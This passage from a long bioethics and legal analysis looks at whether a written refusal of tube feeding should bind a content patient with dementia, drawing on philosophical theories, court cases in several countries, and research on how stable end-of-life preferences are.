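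Seana Shiffrin thinks an important point of autonomy is to let people control their own experience by making choices. In her view, anyone who still has preferences and a will can do this, and others should protect that ability whether or not deeper values lie behind the choice. A defender of Dworkin can agree that this control matters but still insist that expressing one's values is important in a different way, so the earlier self should prevail when the two conflict.

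On Shiffrin's view, Anna's reaching for food deserves respect as an act of will, specifically a choice to eat. That choice gives her carers a strong reason to keep offering food by hand, perhaps even at some risk, and a much weaker reason to insert a tube that bypasses her mouth. If the doctors placed the tube and she kept pulling at it, the same argument would count against the treatment, and her present will would agree with her earlier instruction.

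Jeff McMahan argues that prudential concern, the special concern people have for their own past and future, should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken. At 68, Anna had strong reason to care about the following week and less reason to care about a time when she would have almost none of her memories or plans. For the same reason, her old projects should matter less to the woman she is now.

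This seems to release the surrogate from the patient's earlier instruction, but McMahan concludes that the earlier self should usually take priority if the patient is no longer a person, because her earlier interests were those of a rational and autonomous being and belong to the longer and more unified part of her life. He also assumes that someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in staying alive.

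Jaworska rejects that assumption. She argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake now. A weak earlier preference, such as a wish to avoid complicating relations with relatives the patient did not much like, should clearly give way. She also claims that survival should outweigh even a serious wish to preserve the integrity of one's life, though she admits that this is more controversial.

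For Anna, the disagreement is about how much continued life is worth to someone who enjoys it but cannot think about her future. If it is worth a great deal, even a sincere instruction might not justify withholding an effective treatment. This argument depends on the treatment being effective, because a tube that barely prolonged her life, or made her last months miserable, would not serve the interest that Jaworska wants to protect.

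### What a person without capacity can change under the Uniform Act

Under the Uniform Act, Anna keeps some power over who decides for her and where she lives, but almost none over her own instruction. Section 15 lets a person revoke an instruction by any act that clearly shows she intends to, including a remark to a nurse. She loses this power if a court finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the instruction, or if a qualified professional finds this and, if she objects, a second professional confirms it.

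Anna would have to understand the nature and consequences of her instruction to revoke it, and she probably cannot. But the Act presumes that she can until someone qualified has examined her and found otherwise. Her doctors should therefore not dismiss a clear revocation just because of her dementia diagnosis.

Section 5 gives extra protection to someone who asks to be kept alive. If Anna objected to the finding of incapacity and requested life-sustaining treatment, a second professional's opinion would not be enough to justify withholding it. Outside an emergency, the doctors would have to treat her as having capacity unless she dropped her objection or a court found that she lacked capacity. The court would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond reasonable doubt". The Uniform Law Commission explains this as a policy decision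 that nobody who currently objects to losing life-sustaining treatment should lose it without a court hearing. Anna's contentment would not trigger the rule, because she would have to object to the finding and ask for the treatment.

Under section 14, by contrast, a person who lacks capacity can still disqualify a default surrogate, someone who decides for her because she has no available agent or guardian. She can do this with words or gestures, as long as she clearly communicates that she does not want that person making her health-care decisions. The Commission reasons that patients without capacity may have a strong sense of whom they are uncomfortable with, and that others should respect it. The rule does not cover an agent the patient appointed.

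This could affect Anna more than the rule on revocation. Her son and daughter rank equally. If she made it plain that she did not want her son to decide, her daughter would be the only surrogate, and her daughter's reasonable interpretation of "no longer recognised" could determine whether the doctors place the tube. Anna would then have chosen who interprets her instruction, although she could not change the instruction itself. Turning her face away from her son on a bad afternoon would not be clear enough to rule him out.

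A patient's objection can also limit where others place her. According to the official comment on section 18, if she objects to a nursing-home stay intended to last longer than a set period (the Commission suggests 100 days), a surrogate can consent only if the patient is terminally ill or there is no reasonable alternative. The section's own wording is stricter because it joins the conditions with "or", so her objection alone would prevent a long placement. A state that adopts the Act would do well to clarify which rule it intends.

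A person can give up the right to block a long nursing-home placement by specifically authorising it in a recorded directive. Her surrogate can then consent to the placement even if she later objects. This is similar to a Ulysses clause, in which a person gives up in advance the power to revoke an instruction during a specified future episode. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him while the Sirens sang.

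Section 9 offers a true Ulysses clause only for mental health care, and each state can leave it out. Someone with bipolar disorder might use one to consent in advance to a drug that she expects to refuse when she is manic. The clause prevents her from revoking her directive early in the episode, before anyone has found that she lacks capacity, and her doctors can act on the directive once they have made that finding.

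Because the clause lets doctors disregard an otherwise valid revocation, the Commission added safeguards. The person must put the directive in a separate record and sign it in the physical presence of two adult witnesses. The witnesses must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, she understood the risks and benefits and acted without coercion. Neither witness may be her agent, the agent's partner or, if she lives in a nursing home, a member of its staff.

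Anna could have used such a clause for psychiatric care during dementia, but not for a feeding tube. The usual argument for Ulysses clauses also applies poorly to her. A patient with bipolar disorder may have been through several episodes, and she can expect to recover and judge whether the clause served her well. Anna had never had dementia when she wrote her instruction, and she will not recover from the disease.

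### Later conduct and present wishes in England

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person needs capacity to withdraw an advance refusal, but the Act's rule on "clearly inconsistent" conduct does not mention capacity. One could therefore argue that something a person does after losing capacity can undo her refusal. In *Advance Decisions* (2026), the barrister Alex Ruck Keene is cautious about this argument. He thinks a person making a refusal needs to understand that it may bind her doctors even if she later indicates that she does not want it to.

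Mr Justice Poole considered this problem in *Re PW* (2021), at an emergency telephone hearing held overnight. Mrs W was an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease and severe anaemia from a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had signed a witnessed refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances". She could die at any moment without a transfusion, but might live another five to ten years if she had one.

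A geriatrician asked Mrs W whether she would accept blood if it would save her life. She said she would if it was "clean", meaning free from disease. Thirty minutes later she refused. When the doctor told her she would die, she answered, "In that case, I'll die," and said she had made her peace with Jehovah. He first noted that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse. On reflection he changed his mind, because her second answers now seemed formulaic to him, while the first had shown some thought.

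The judge decided that Mrs W lacked capacity, that her refusal was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests. According to Mental Health Law Online's case note on *Re PW*, her inconsistent acts included giving her children a lasting power of attorney and asking for the removal of a do-not-resuscitate notice. Neither is strong evidence against the refusal, because she had expressly withheld from her children the power to decide about life-sustaining treatment, and a Jehovah's Witness can want resuscitation without wanting blood. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* (2021) records the opposing argument that her conduct did not meet the Act's requirement of being "clearly" inconsistent.

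The hospital also relied on Mrs W's brief agreement to a transfusion. But the grounds included things she had done before her admission, so the case does not show that words spoken without capacity can cancel a refusal by themselves. Such words are also hard to interpret. Mrs W's poor memory affected both of her answers, but the doctor found the one that favoured treatment more genuine.

Present wishes have more influence when there is no valid earlier refusal. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness, who would probably die within days without the operation. He opposed it and said angels had told him he was going to heaven. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who visited him in hospital, found that he lacked capacity but refused to authorise the amputation, because forcing it on him would take away what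 independence and dignity he had left.

The court put Mr B's wishes ahead of a medical view of his welfare, and he had given no conflicting instruction while he had capacity. He could also talk about the operation, whereas Anna's doctors have to guess what her behaviour implies about a tube. If her written refusal were invalid in England, *Wye Valley* would still be a good reason to take her behaviour seriously when deciding on her best interests, and an equally good one if she resisted the tube.

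The UK Supreme Court has since given present wishes a direct legal effect in decisions about where people live. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise a code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the court whether the revision was compatible with the right to liberty in article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Seven judges unanimously held that it was in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, decided on 2 June 2026.

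The UK Supreme Court has overruled its own *Cheshire West* decision of 2014. Under that decision, a person who lacked capacity to decide on her living arrangements was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, however happy she was. The court now looks at all the circumstances, and a person who lacks that capacity can still give valid consent to confinement if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them.

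*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that a resident who understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object can give tacit consent by not objecting. Inferring consent this way is risky where staff use sedatives or residents have learned not to complain. The judges accepted that sedation is relevant if it could suppress objections, and held that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Three charities had argued against treating people who lack capacity for the decision as able to consent. Residents who are treated as consenting could lose the legal safeguards that come with a deprivation of liberty, including the right to a speedy court review.

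The ruling took effect in England immediately, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. If Anna lived in an English care home with locked doors, her evident contentment could help show that she was not deprived of her liberty. But it would not amount to consent to a feeding tube, because the judges kept consent to confinement separate from the domestic test of capacity. Anna could know whether she was happy in the home without understanding what the tube would do to her.

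### Assisted dying on an advance request

Dutch law allows a doctor to perform euthanasia based on an earlier written request from someone who can no longer express her will. In 2016, a nursing home doctor did so for a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The woman had asked for euthanasia if dementia forced her into a home, but had also written that she wanted to choose the moment. Once there, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was not yet time.

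The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman stirred and tried to get up during the procedure, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, but a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that decision and, in a separate ruling, overturned the disciplinary warning against the doctor.

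The Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow such a request if it covers the patient's situation and the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor can interpret unclear wording in light of the circumstances and does not have to ask the patient to confirm a wish the patient can no longer understand. But the doctor must watch for words or behaviour suggesting that the patient's condition differs from the one the patient had in mind when writing the request. A gesture of resistance is therefore evidence for the doctor to assess, but it does not automatically stop the procedure.

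Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024, with stricter conditions for both making a request and acting on it. A person must already have a diagnosis of a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity. With a professional's help, she describes the signs that should later count as her consent. When they appear, doctors must also have reason to believe that she is suffering unbearably and that nothing acceptable to her would relieve her suffering. The Canadian Criminal Code still does not permit such requests, so the province has instructed its prosecutors not to charge doctors who follow its rules.

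In Quebec, if a patient who lacks capacity appears to refuse at the time, the doctor must respect the refusal and cannot rely on her earlier request to continue. This gives her a veto that the Dutch patient did not have. The doctor must still judge whether she is refusing, because a patient who pulls her arm away may be refusing to die or may just dislike needles.

Neither regime would allow a doctor to end Anna's life, because she never asked for it and does not appear to be suffering unbearably. Quebec's rule is still relevant to her case because it shows that an instruction can have legal force but give way to a refusal by someone without capacity. The rule is easier to justify when the instruction is to end the patient's life, because stopping leaves her as she was and the doctor can reconsider later. In Anna's case, giving priority to her apparent wish to live could mean performing a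 medical procedure she had refused.

### Will and preferences

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to abandon the framework that all these rules share. The Committee monitors the UN disability convention, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), its guidance on that right, the Committee rejected every test that removes a person's legal power to decide because of poor decision-making skills. It said states should replace surrogates who impose a view of the person's best interests with supporters who help the person decide.

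The Committee recognised that supporters will sometimes be unable to find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, and should then act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". In *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, De Sabbata (2020) describes this as using the person's behaviour, her earlier statements and the context to work out which choice is closest to what she would want. This resembles substituted judgment, except that her current behaviour counts as evidence from the start.

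In Anna's case, that means considering the document, the food and the remark about the friend together. The Committee gave no rule for when they conflict. It did say that a person should specify in her directive when it takes effect, so that the timing does not depend on an assessment of her capacity. Anna tried to do that with her condition about recognition.

The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes resolving such conflicts by distinguishing a person's will from her preferences. Her will is her deeply held and reasonably stable beliefs, values and commitments. A preference is what she wants at the moment, however strongly. The two usually agree. When they don't, he argues, others should normally act on her will. For example, a man whose delusions make him refuse food prefers not to eat, but his will is to live.

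Szmukler's distinction seems to favour Anna's document, since a considered written refusal looks more like will than reaching for a spoon does. But one sentence written at 68 does not prove a stable commitment, and her envy of the friend could be a sign that her commitment was changing while she still had capacity. Her attachment to her daughter may also be older and deeper than her opinion of feeding tubes. The surrogate can use the distinction to work out what to look for, but still has to decide which of these was Anna's will.

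Supporters of the Committee's position warn that letting other people discount what a disabled woman wants now, because it does not fit their account of her deeper values, brings back a test of capacity under another name. Szmukler can reply that the distinction between present wishes and deeper values applies to everyone, disabled or not, and that a surrogate who treats every momentary preference as decisive may abandon someone when she most needs help.

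Other critics think the Committee was wrong to reject capacity tests in the first place. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather object, as De Sabbata reports, that advance directives make little sense without a distinction between having and lacking capacity, because people write them for the time when they will lack it. John Dawson complains that the Committee did not explain when support turns into deciding for someone, or what to do when that person has left no clear record of their views. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group, argues that the convention's text does not require states to abolish surrogate decision-making.

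De Sabbata accepts some of this but replies that the older model has many of the same defects. Dementia takes away abilities gradually and unevenly. A patient can seem lost one day and aware the next, or express a clear wish once someone moves her to a quieter room and explains the choice more simply. Before relying on anyone's theory of her will, Anna's carers could take her somewhere quiet on a day when she knows her daughter, explain the choice simply, show her the tube and watch how she responds. Her response would not revoke what she wrote, but it would be the first evidence of her present wishes about the tube rather than the food.

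## Reconstructing what the person would have chosen

If Anna's document doesn't settle her case, her surrogate has to work out what she would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. The surrogate collects evidence of how Anna thought about illness and treatment, and decides how much weight to give each item. The surrogate then imagines what Anna would decide if she had capacity, and checks whether the answer is certain enough to act on. American judges have written much more about the evidence and the certainty than about the imagined decision, which philosophers have found to be the weakest part of the method.

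### Collecting and weighing the evidence

Claire Conroy was 84 and lived in a New Jersey nursing home. She was bedridden, severely demented and unable to speak, and nurses fed her through a tube from her nose to her stomach. She sometimes moaned when they moved her and sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair. Her nephew, her guardian and only surviving blood relative, asked a court to let him have the tube removed.

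Conroy had left no instructions. Her nephew testified that she feared doctors and that the family couldn't bring one in even when she had pneumonia. Once, when she was already confused, she had refused to sign herself into a hospital. He was sure she would never have allowed the tube. She died with it in place while the case was on appeal, but the judges ruled anyway, because patients like her often die before a court can decide.

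The resulting opinion, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Matter of Conroy* (1985), describes in detail the evidence a surrogate can use. This includes a living will, a spoken instruction to a relative, friend or doctor, and a power of attorney. The person's remarks about other people's treatment, her religious beliefs and any consistent pattern in her own medical decisions also count. The court admitted that it had been wrong in the Quinlan case to disregard what Karen Quinlan had told her friends.

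The weight of a statement depends on how recently the person made it, how much thought she had given it, how consistent and mature she was, and how specifically she addressed the treatment and the condition. An offhand remark she made when young and healthy is not clear proof of her wishes twenty years later, but a considered position might be, especially if she wrote it down and held it for years, or acted on it in a comparable situation.

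By these criteria Anna's document is good evidence, much better than her remark about the friend. But nobody has said how much thought she gave it or whether she ever repeated what it says, so the surrogate should ask Anna's daughter, friends and doctor. If she wrote it after months at the bedside of a sister who was fed by tube, it is much stronger evidence than if she copied it from a magazine.

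A person's religion may be weaker evidence of their wishes than one would expect. Conroy was a Roman Catholic, and a priest testified that removing her feeding tube would be consistent with Church teaching. His testimony showed that a Catholic could choose removal, but not that Conroy would have.

The court also required medical evidence. A surrogate needs at least as much information as a patient would need before giving or refusing consent, including the prognosis with and without treatment, the pain involved and the alternatives. Anna's surrogate can't say what she would have chosen without knowing whether a tube would prolong her life and how it would feel to live with one.

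### The three tests in *Conroy*

The court allowed a surrogate to refuse or stop life-sustaining treatment if the case met one of three tests:

- **Subjective.** It is clear that this particular patient would have refused the treatment in these circumstances. What a reasonable or average person would choose is irrelevant.
- **Limited-objective.** There is some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, and the burdens of her life with the treatment markedly outweigh its pleasures and satisfactions. The burdens are unavoidable pain and suffering, minus any pain that stopping the treatment would cause.
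- **Pure-objective.** No evidence of her wishes is necessary, but the burdens must clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and her pain must be so severe that treating her would be inhumane. A surrogate cannot use this test if she had asked to be kept alive despite pain.

The less a surrogate knows about the patient's wishes, the more the surrogate has to prove that the patient is suffering. The judges acknowledged that only the subjective test rests on self-determination. They called it "naive" to claim that a surrogate without adequate proof of someone's wishes is carrying them out, and they based the other two tests on the patient's best interests in a narrow sense. They also barred anyone from weighing her social usefulness or the value of her life to others. If the evidence is equivocal, the surrogate should err on the side of keeping her alive.

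Anna's surrogate could refuse the tube only under the subjective test. Her document is trustworthy evidence, but she seems content, so the burdens of her life do not markedly outweigh its pleasures and neither objective test is met. If the tube caused her constant distress, that might change. The court also limited its ruling to elderly nursing-home residents with severe, permanent impairments who would probably die within about a year, and Anna's doctors would have to say whether she is one of them.

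### Clear and convincing evidence

Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in Missouri in January 1983 and was without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She never regained awareness, and experts thought she could live another thirty years on a feeding tube. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. The main evidence of her wishes was a "somewhat serious" conversation about a year before the accident, in which she told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable" and would want to go on living only if she could live at least halfway normally.

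The trial judge thought her remarks suggested that she would want the feeding to stop. The Missouri Supreme Court found them unreliable and required clear and convincing evidence. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the federal Constitution allows a state to set that standard. Other states need not do so. The majority noted that Cruzan had not spoken about withdrawing medical treatment, or about food and water. It accepted that her parents were loving, but held that a state need not assume that a family's view matches the patient's.

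The opinion quotes two definitions of the standard. In New Jersey, the evidence must give the judge "a firm belief or conviction" that the claim is true. In New York, it must show that the patient "held a firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in circumstances like the present ones. The New York definition is harder to satisfy because it also requires the patient's own view to have been firm. A judge could be almost certain that Anna mildly disliked the idea of a feeding tube and still find no settled commitment to refusing one.

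In *Eichner*, a 1981 New York case, the evidence was strong enough. The patient, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, was in a vegetative state on a respirator. He had said more than once in formal discussions of the Quinlan case, most recently two months before his heart stopped, that he would not want extraordinary means used to keep him alive in such a condition. He had considered almost exactly the situation he ended up in, whereas Cruzan had described a kind of life she would dislike.

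*O'Connor* (1988), a later New York case, is medically closer to Anna's. The same court ordered a feeding tube for a 77-year-old woman who had lost capacity after several strokes, despite her family's objection, because it found no clear and convincing evidence that she had intended to refuse one. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the evidence in that case was arguably stronger than the evidence in Cruzan's. Anna's evidence is considerably stronger than either woman's because she refused tube feeding in writing, but a New York judge would still have to ask whether she was committed to refusing it even while she could still recognise her daughter.

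The Supreme Court of California applied the standard to a conscious patient in *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001). Robert Wendland was injured in a car accident in 1993 and spent 16 months in a coma. He woke severely impaired. He could not swallow or communicate, but he could follow simple commands after much coaching. His wife Rose, who was his conservator (court-appointed guardian), wanted to stop the tube feeding, and his mother went to court to prevent it. Robert's brother and Rose both testified that Robert had said he would not want to live on life support, and he had told several people he would not want to live like a "vegetable".

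The judges unanimously held that this was not enough. They ruled that a conservator who wants to end a patient's tube feeding needs clear and convincing evidence that stopping matches the patient's wishes or is in the patient's best interest. The rule applies when the patient is conscious, is not terminally ill, and has neither left formal instructions nor appointed an agent. The court had two main reasons for treating Wendland differently from a patient in a vegetative state or one with an agent. A conscious patient may feel the effects of dehydration. And people choose an agent because they trust that person to know their wishes, but nobody can assume the same of a conservator.

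For most other medical decisions by conservators, the court kept the ordinary standard of "more likely than not". It did not say which standard applies when relatives decide without a conservator, and two lawyers who wrote about the case together disagreed. Jon Eisenberg, who had filed a brief supporting Rose, thought the ordinary standard was enough. Clark Kelso thought the court's reasoning required the higher one. Anna left a written instruction, so the rule in *Wendland* may not apply to her, but the concern about conscious patients clearly does.

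### How certain the surrogate has to be

A standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. In *Cruzan*, the majority thought Missouri could put more of that risk on those who wanted to stop treatment, because a mistaken decision to stop ends in death, while a mistaken decision to continue might be corrected later if new evidence turned up, medicine advanced or the law changed.

Justice William Brennan replied in his dissent that a mistake in either direction is irreversible for the patient. Someone kept alive against her wishes cannot get those years back. During that time, she remains in a condition she would have found degrading, her family continues to suffer, and the way people remember her changes.

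Later events support both sides. Later in 1990, former colleagues of Cruzan's reported further conversations with her, and a Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing. She died that December after doctors removed the tube. The mistake, if it was one, was corrected, as the majority had said it might be, but it had lasted for years.

The disagreement is easier to see with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the person would have wanted treatment withdrawn. Suppose that wrongly continuing has a cost of 1, wrongly withdrawing has a cost of *k*, and a correct decision costs nothing. Withdrawing is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is *k*(1 − *p*). Continuing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*. Withdrawing is the better choice only when

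*k*(1 − *p*) < *p*, which is the same as *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

The surrogate should withdraw only when *p* is above 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, above 0.8 if wrongly withdrawing is four times as bad as wrongly continuing, and above 0.9 if it is nine times as bad. The *Cruzan* majority's argument is a reason to set *k* well above 1, and Brennan's is a reason to set it closer to 1. Courts do not state their standards as numbers like these, and 0.8 is not a translation of "clear and convincing".

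Suppose Anna's surrogate reads the document, makes some allowance for her good days, and puts *p* at 0.8, which means odds of four to one that she would have refused the tube. The surrogate then considers the remark about the friend. If Anna was half as likely to make that remark while she still wanted to refuse as after changing her mind, the odds halve to two to one and *p* falls to about 0.67. The surrogate should now refuse the tube only if *k* is below 2, instead of below 4. So the son's recollection changes the decision only if *k* is between 2 and 4. These figures are invented, and a real surrogate's estimate of *p* could be badly wrong.

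The value of *k* also depends on the patient. Anna's contentment raises it, because wrongly refusing the tube could deprive her of months that she would enjoy. Doubts about whether feeding tubes prolong life in advanced dementia lower it, because she would lose little if the tube were useless. Wrongly inserting a tube also harms the patient. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the majority in *Cruzan*, noted that many patients fed through the nose have to be restrained, with their hands in large mittens, so that they don't pull the tube out.

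A trial period would make it easier to correct a mistaken decision to insert the tube, if the surrogate can stop the feeding later. The New Jersey Supreme Court saw no legal difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. It warned that if stopping were harder than not starting, families and doctors might not try treatments at all. The Uniform Act's rule on people who have depended on tube feeding for a long time makes stopping somewhat harder, so Anna's surrogate would do well to set a date to review the trial.

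### What the surrogate holds fixed

The calculation assumes there is a fact about what Anna would have decided, and that the surrogate is only unsure what it is. The philosophers Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen challenged this assumption in *"What the patient would have decided"* (2007), arguing that the usual wording of substituted judgment doesn't specify the imaginary situation well enough to have a single answer. Anna does not have capacity, so the surrogate has to imagine her with it, and the answer depends on what else about her changes as a result.

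A surrogate who imagines Anna as healthy will conclude that she would decline a feeding tube, because a healthy Anna can swallow. The surrogate can easily avoid this mistake by imagining her still ill, with only her ability to decide restored. The judges in *Quinlan* did this when they imagined Karen briefly lucid. But they did not say whose values and feelings the lucid Karen would have, an omission that seemed harmless because Karen was in a vegetative state.

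For Anna it matters a great deal, as two versions of the question show:

- **Anna at 68 considers her future.** The surrogate holds fixed the values she had when she wrote the document. She learns everything about her present condition, including the good days and the contentment, but she regards them as facts about someone she would rather not become. She probably refuses the tube, although knowing that she would still sometimes recognise her daughter might make her hesitate.
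- **Anna at 75 becomes lucid for an hour.** The surrogate holds fixed her present feelings, including her pleasure in food and in her daughter's visits, and restores only her understanding. She no longer dreads the condition, because she is living in it and finds it pleasant enough. She may well accept the tube.

A surrogate could also imagine questioning Anna as she was just before she lost capacity, when she envied her friend. More testimony would not show which version of Anna is the correct one to question. A surrogate might put the probability of refusal at 0.9 for the first version and 0.3 for the second, even if certain of every fact about her life.

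A defender of the orthodox order would choose the version based on Anna's earlier values. That choice is reasonable, but it assumes that Dworkin is right about earlier and present selves. Someone who agrees with Dresser or Jaworska would imagine the situation differently. A surrogate who asks only "what would she have decided?" may therefore take a side in that moral argument without noticing. Other theorists would give the imagined Anna fuller knowledge and more time to reflect, so the surrogate would also have to specify what she knows and how long she reflects.

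### Her values or her interests

In *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), Phillips and Wendler propose that a surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. In their view, what she would have decided is a useful rule of thumb, since people usually decide in line with their values, but it does not define the standard.

Their best example is a patient who always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she had capacity, she would refuse again. If she refused because her religion forbids piercing the body, the surrogate should refuse for her. If she refused because of a phobia that she regretted and never managed to overcome, the surrogate should accept the drugs, because refusing out of a fear she regretted would not respect her. The same reasoning applies to a man who, under stress, made medical decisions without considering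 his family and always apologised afterwards. A surrogate who copied his usual choices would continue a habit he wanted to break.

This is an improvement, because it lets the surrogate correct what the person would have recognised as mistakes. It also allows that several options may fit her values equally well, so the surrogate need not search for one right answer. But it only partly answers the objection about what to hold fixed. Anna may never have considered a life in which she was content and knew her daughter some of the time. To decide whether that fits the life she valued, the surrogate has to extend her old values to a situation she didn't address, and may have to ask how she would have regarded it.

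For Anna, the answer depends on why she chose recognition as her condition, as it did on Dworkin's view. Phillips and Wendler follow the values a person most recently endorsed while she had capacity, and disregard any she had abandoned by then. The remark about the friend would therefore matter if it showed that Anna had come to value staying alive for her family's sake.

Phillips and Wendler set aside patients whose present wishes conflict with their surrogate's choice. If Anna's reaching for food counts as an objection to letting her die, their account offers no way to weigh it.

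In 2010, Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed a larger change, a model of "substituted interests" in which the surrogate uses the patient's values to decide what is best for her as a particular person. Sulmasy explains in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* that relatives can rarely know what a patient would have wanted in a specific medical situation, but are much better at describing who she is and what she cares about. A doctor then helps apply this knowledge to the treatment decision and makes a recommendation, so the family does not have to decide alone. Sulmasy and Snyder acknowledge that their model could bring back medical paternalism.

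The two accounts often recommend the same treatment. Phillips and Wendler use the example of a Jehovah's Witness who very much wanted a life without blood products to show where they differ. On the endorsed-life account, the surrogate refuses the transfusion. On the substituted-interests account, the surrogate treats his opposition as important but also asks whether the extra years of life would outweigh the harm of overriding it, and so might refuse for an old man and accept for a young one.

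Much of the disagreement is about whether a person's interests depend entirely on her values. If they do, the two surrogates should usually agree. If Anna also has an interest in pleasant months that she wouldn't have valued at 68, a surrogate following Sulmasy and Snyder can count it directly, without pretending that her earlier self would have cared. This approach avoids the puzzle about the imaginary Anna, but it treats her written refusal as a guide that other considerations can outweigh. Sulmasy and Snyder would let patients limit that effect by stating whether they want their preferences followed strictly or loosely, but Anna left no such statement.

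### People who never had capacity

Reconstructing a person's choice is hardest to defend when the person has never been able to make one. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a profound intellectual disability and lived in a Massachusetts state institution when he developed leukaemia. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the state's highest court allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy. It reasoned that people have the same dignity whether or not they can make their own decisions, so Saikewicz had the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else. The court used substituted judgment to exercise that right for him.

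The court told judges to imagine what Saikewicz would choose if he had capacity, while counting his present and future lack of capacity among his reasons. That keeps one fact about him fixed, but a Saikewicz who could understand chemotherapy would have had a different life and different values, and nobody had any evidence of what they would be. In practice the judges relied on how the treatment would affect the actual man. It would make him ill for reasons he could not understand, staff might have to restrain him, and at best it would extend his life for a while. These are good reasons, but they concern his interests rather than what he would have chosen.

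New York's highest court refused to follow this reasoning in the case of John Storar, a 52-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability and bladder cancer. The court said it was "unrealistic" to try to determine what he would want if he had capacity, and ruled that his blood transfusions should continue. The two courts reached opposite results, but a judge applying a best-interests standard could have reached both. Storar's transfusions did not cause excessive pain, and he would have deteriorated without them, whereas Saikewicz faced a frightening treatment with limited benefit.

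The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has never had the capacity for complex medical decisions may still care deeply about a relationship, or about painting or dancing. Her surrogate should try to see the treatment from her point of view, which in practice can closely resemble substituted judgment. But she has no past autonomous choices to respect, so the surrogate can overrule something she values if honoring it would destroy other things that matter to her.

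## How accurate written, human and machine evidence of wishes is

Nobody can check a surrogate's reconstruction against the choice Anna would have made, because she can't confirm it now and never will if she dies without the tube. Even patients who recover may not answer as they would have before they fell ill, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Researchers instead ask people who still have capacity to imagine being gravely ill and say which treatments they would accept. They then test whether the same people give the same answers later, or whether a relative or a computer program can predict the answers. Such studies can't show what someone would want after years of dementia.

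### Written instructions

Anna's document is seven years old, so it matters how often people change their minds. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had questioned people more than once. Of the 24 with enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same, 17 found that more than 70% did. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which supports Anna's document. But preferences were less stable among older adults without a serious illness than among the seriously ill, and if Anna was healthy at 68, she belonged to the less stable group. The studies measured stability too differently to be combined into one estimate.

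A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is much less reassuring. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of those studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The reviewers conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on what patients recorded earlier.

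The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient's wishes as unstable if they changed at least once during a study, and researchers found more change when they asked more often. Among the better studies, each extra interview was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients whose wishes changed.

Suppose everyone in a study either accepts or refuses a treatment, and has a 10% chance of switching between one interview and the next. By the second interview, 10% have switched. By the seventh, 47% have switched at least once, but some have switched back, so only 37% give a different answer from their first. Anna's surrogate needs the 37% figure, because the surrogate has to judge whether Anna's last view while she had capacity still matched what she wrote.

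In the newer review, patients' preferences shifted with their health, mood and understanding of their illness, which is a reason to ask about the circumstances in which someone wrote a directive. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a 2025 review, most studies of changing preferences followed white older adults living at home in North America or Europe, so researchers know much less about other groups.

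A stable preference is little use if the document doesn't address the decision. In *Do Advance Directives Provide Instructions That Direct Care?*, Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997) examined the records of 4,804 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. They found 688 directives, most of which only named a surrogate or repeated the standard wording of a living will. Just 36 gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and 22 of those, about 3% of all the directives, refused it in the situation the patient was in. The forms have changed since, so the share may be higher today. Anna's document is more specific than nearly all of these because it names tube feeding.

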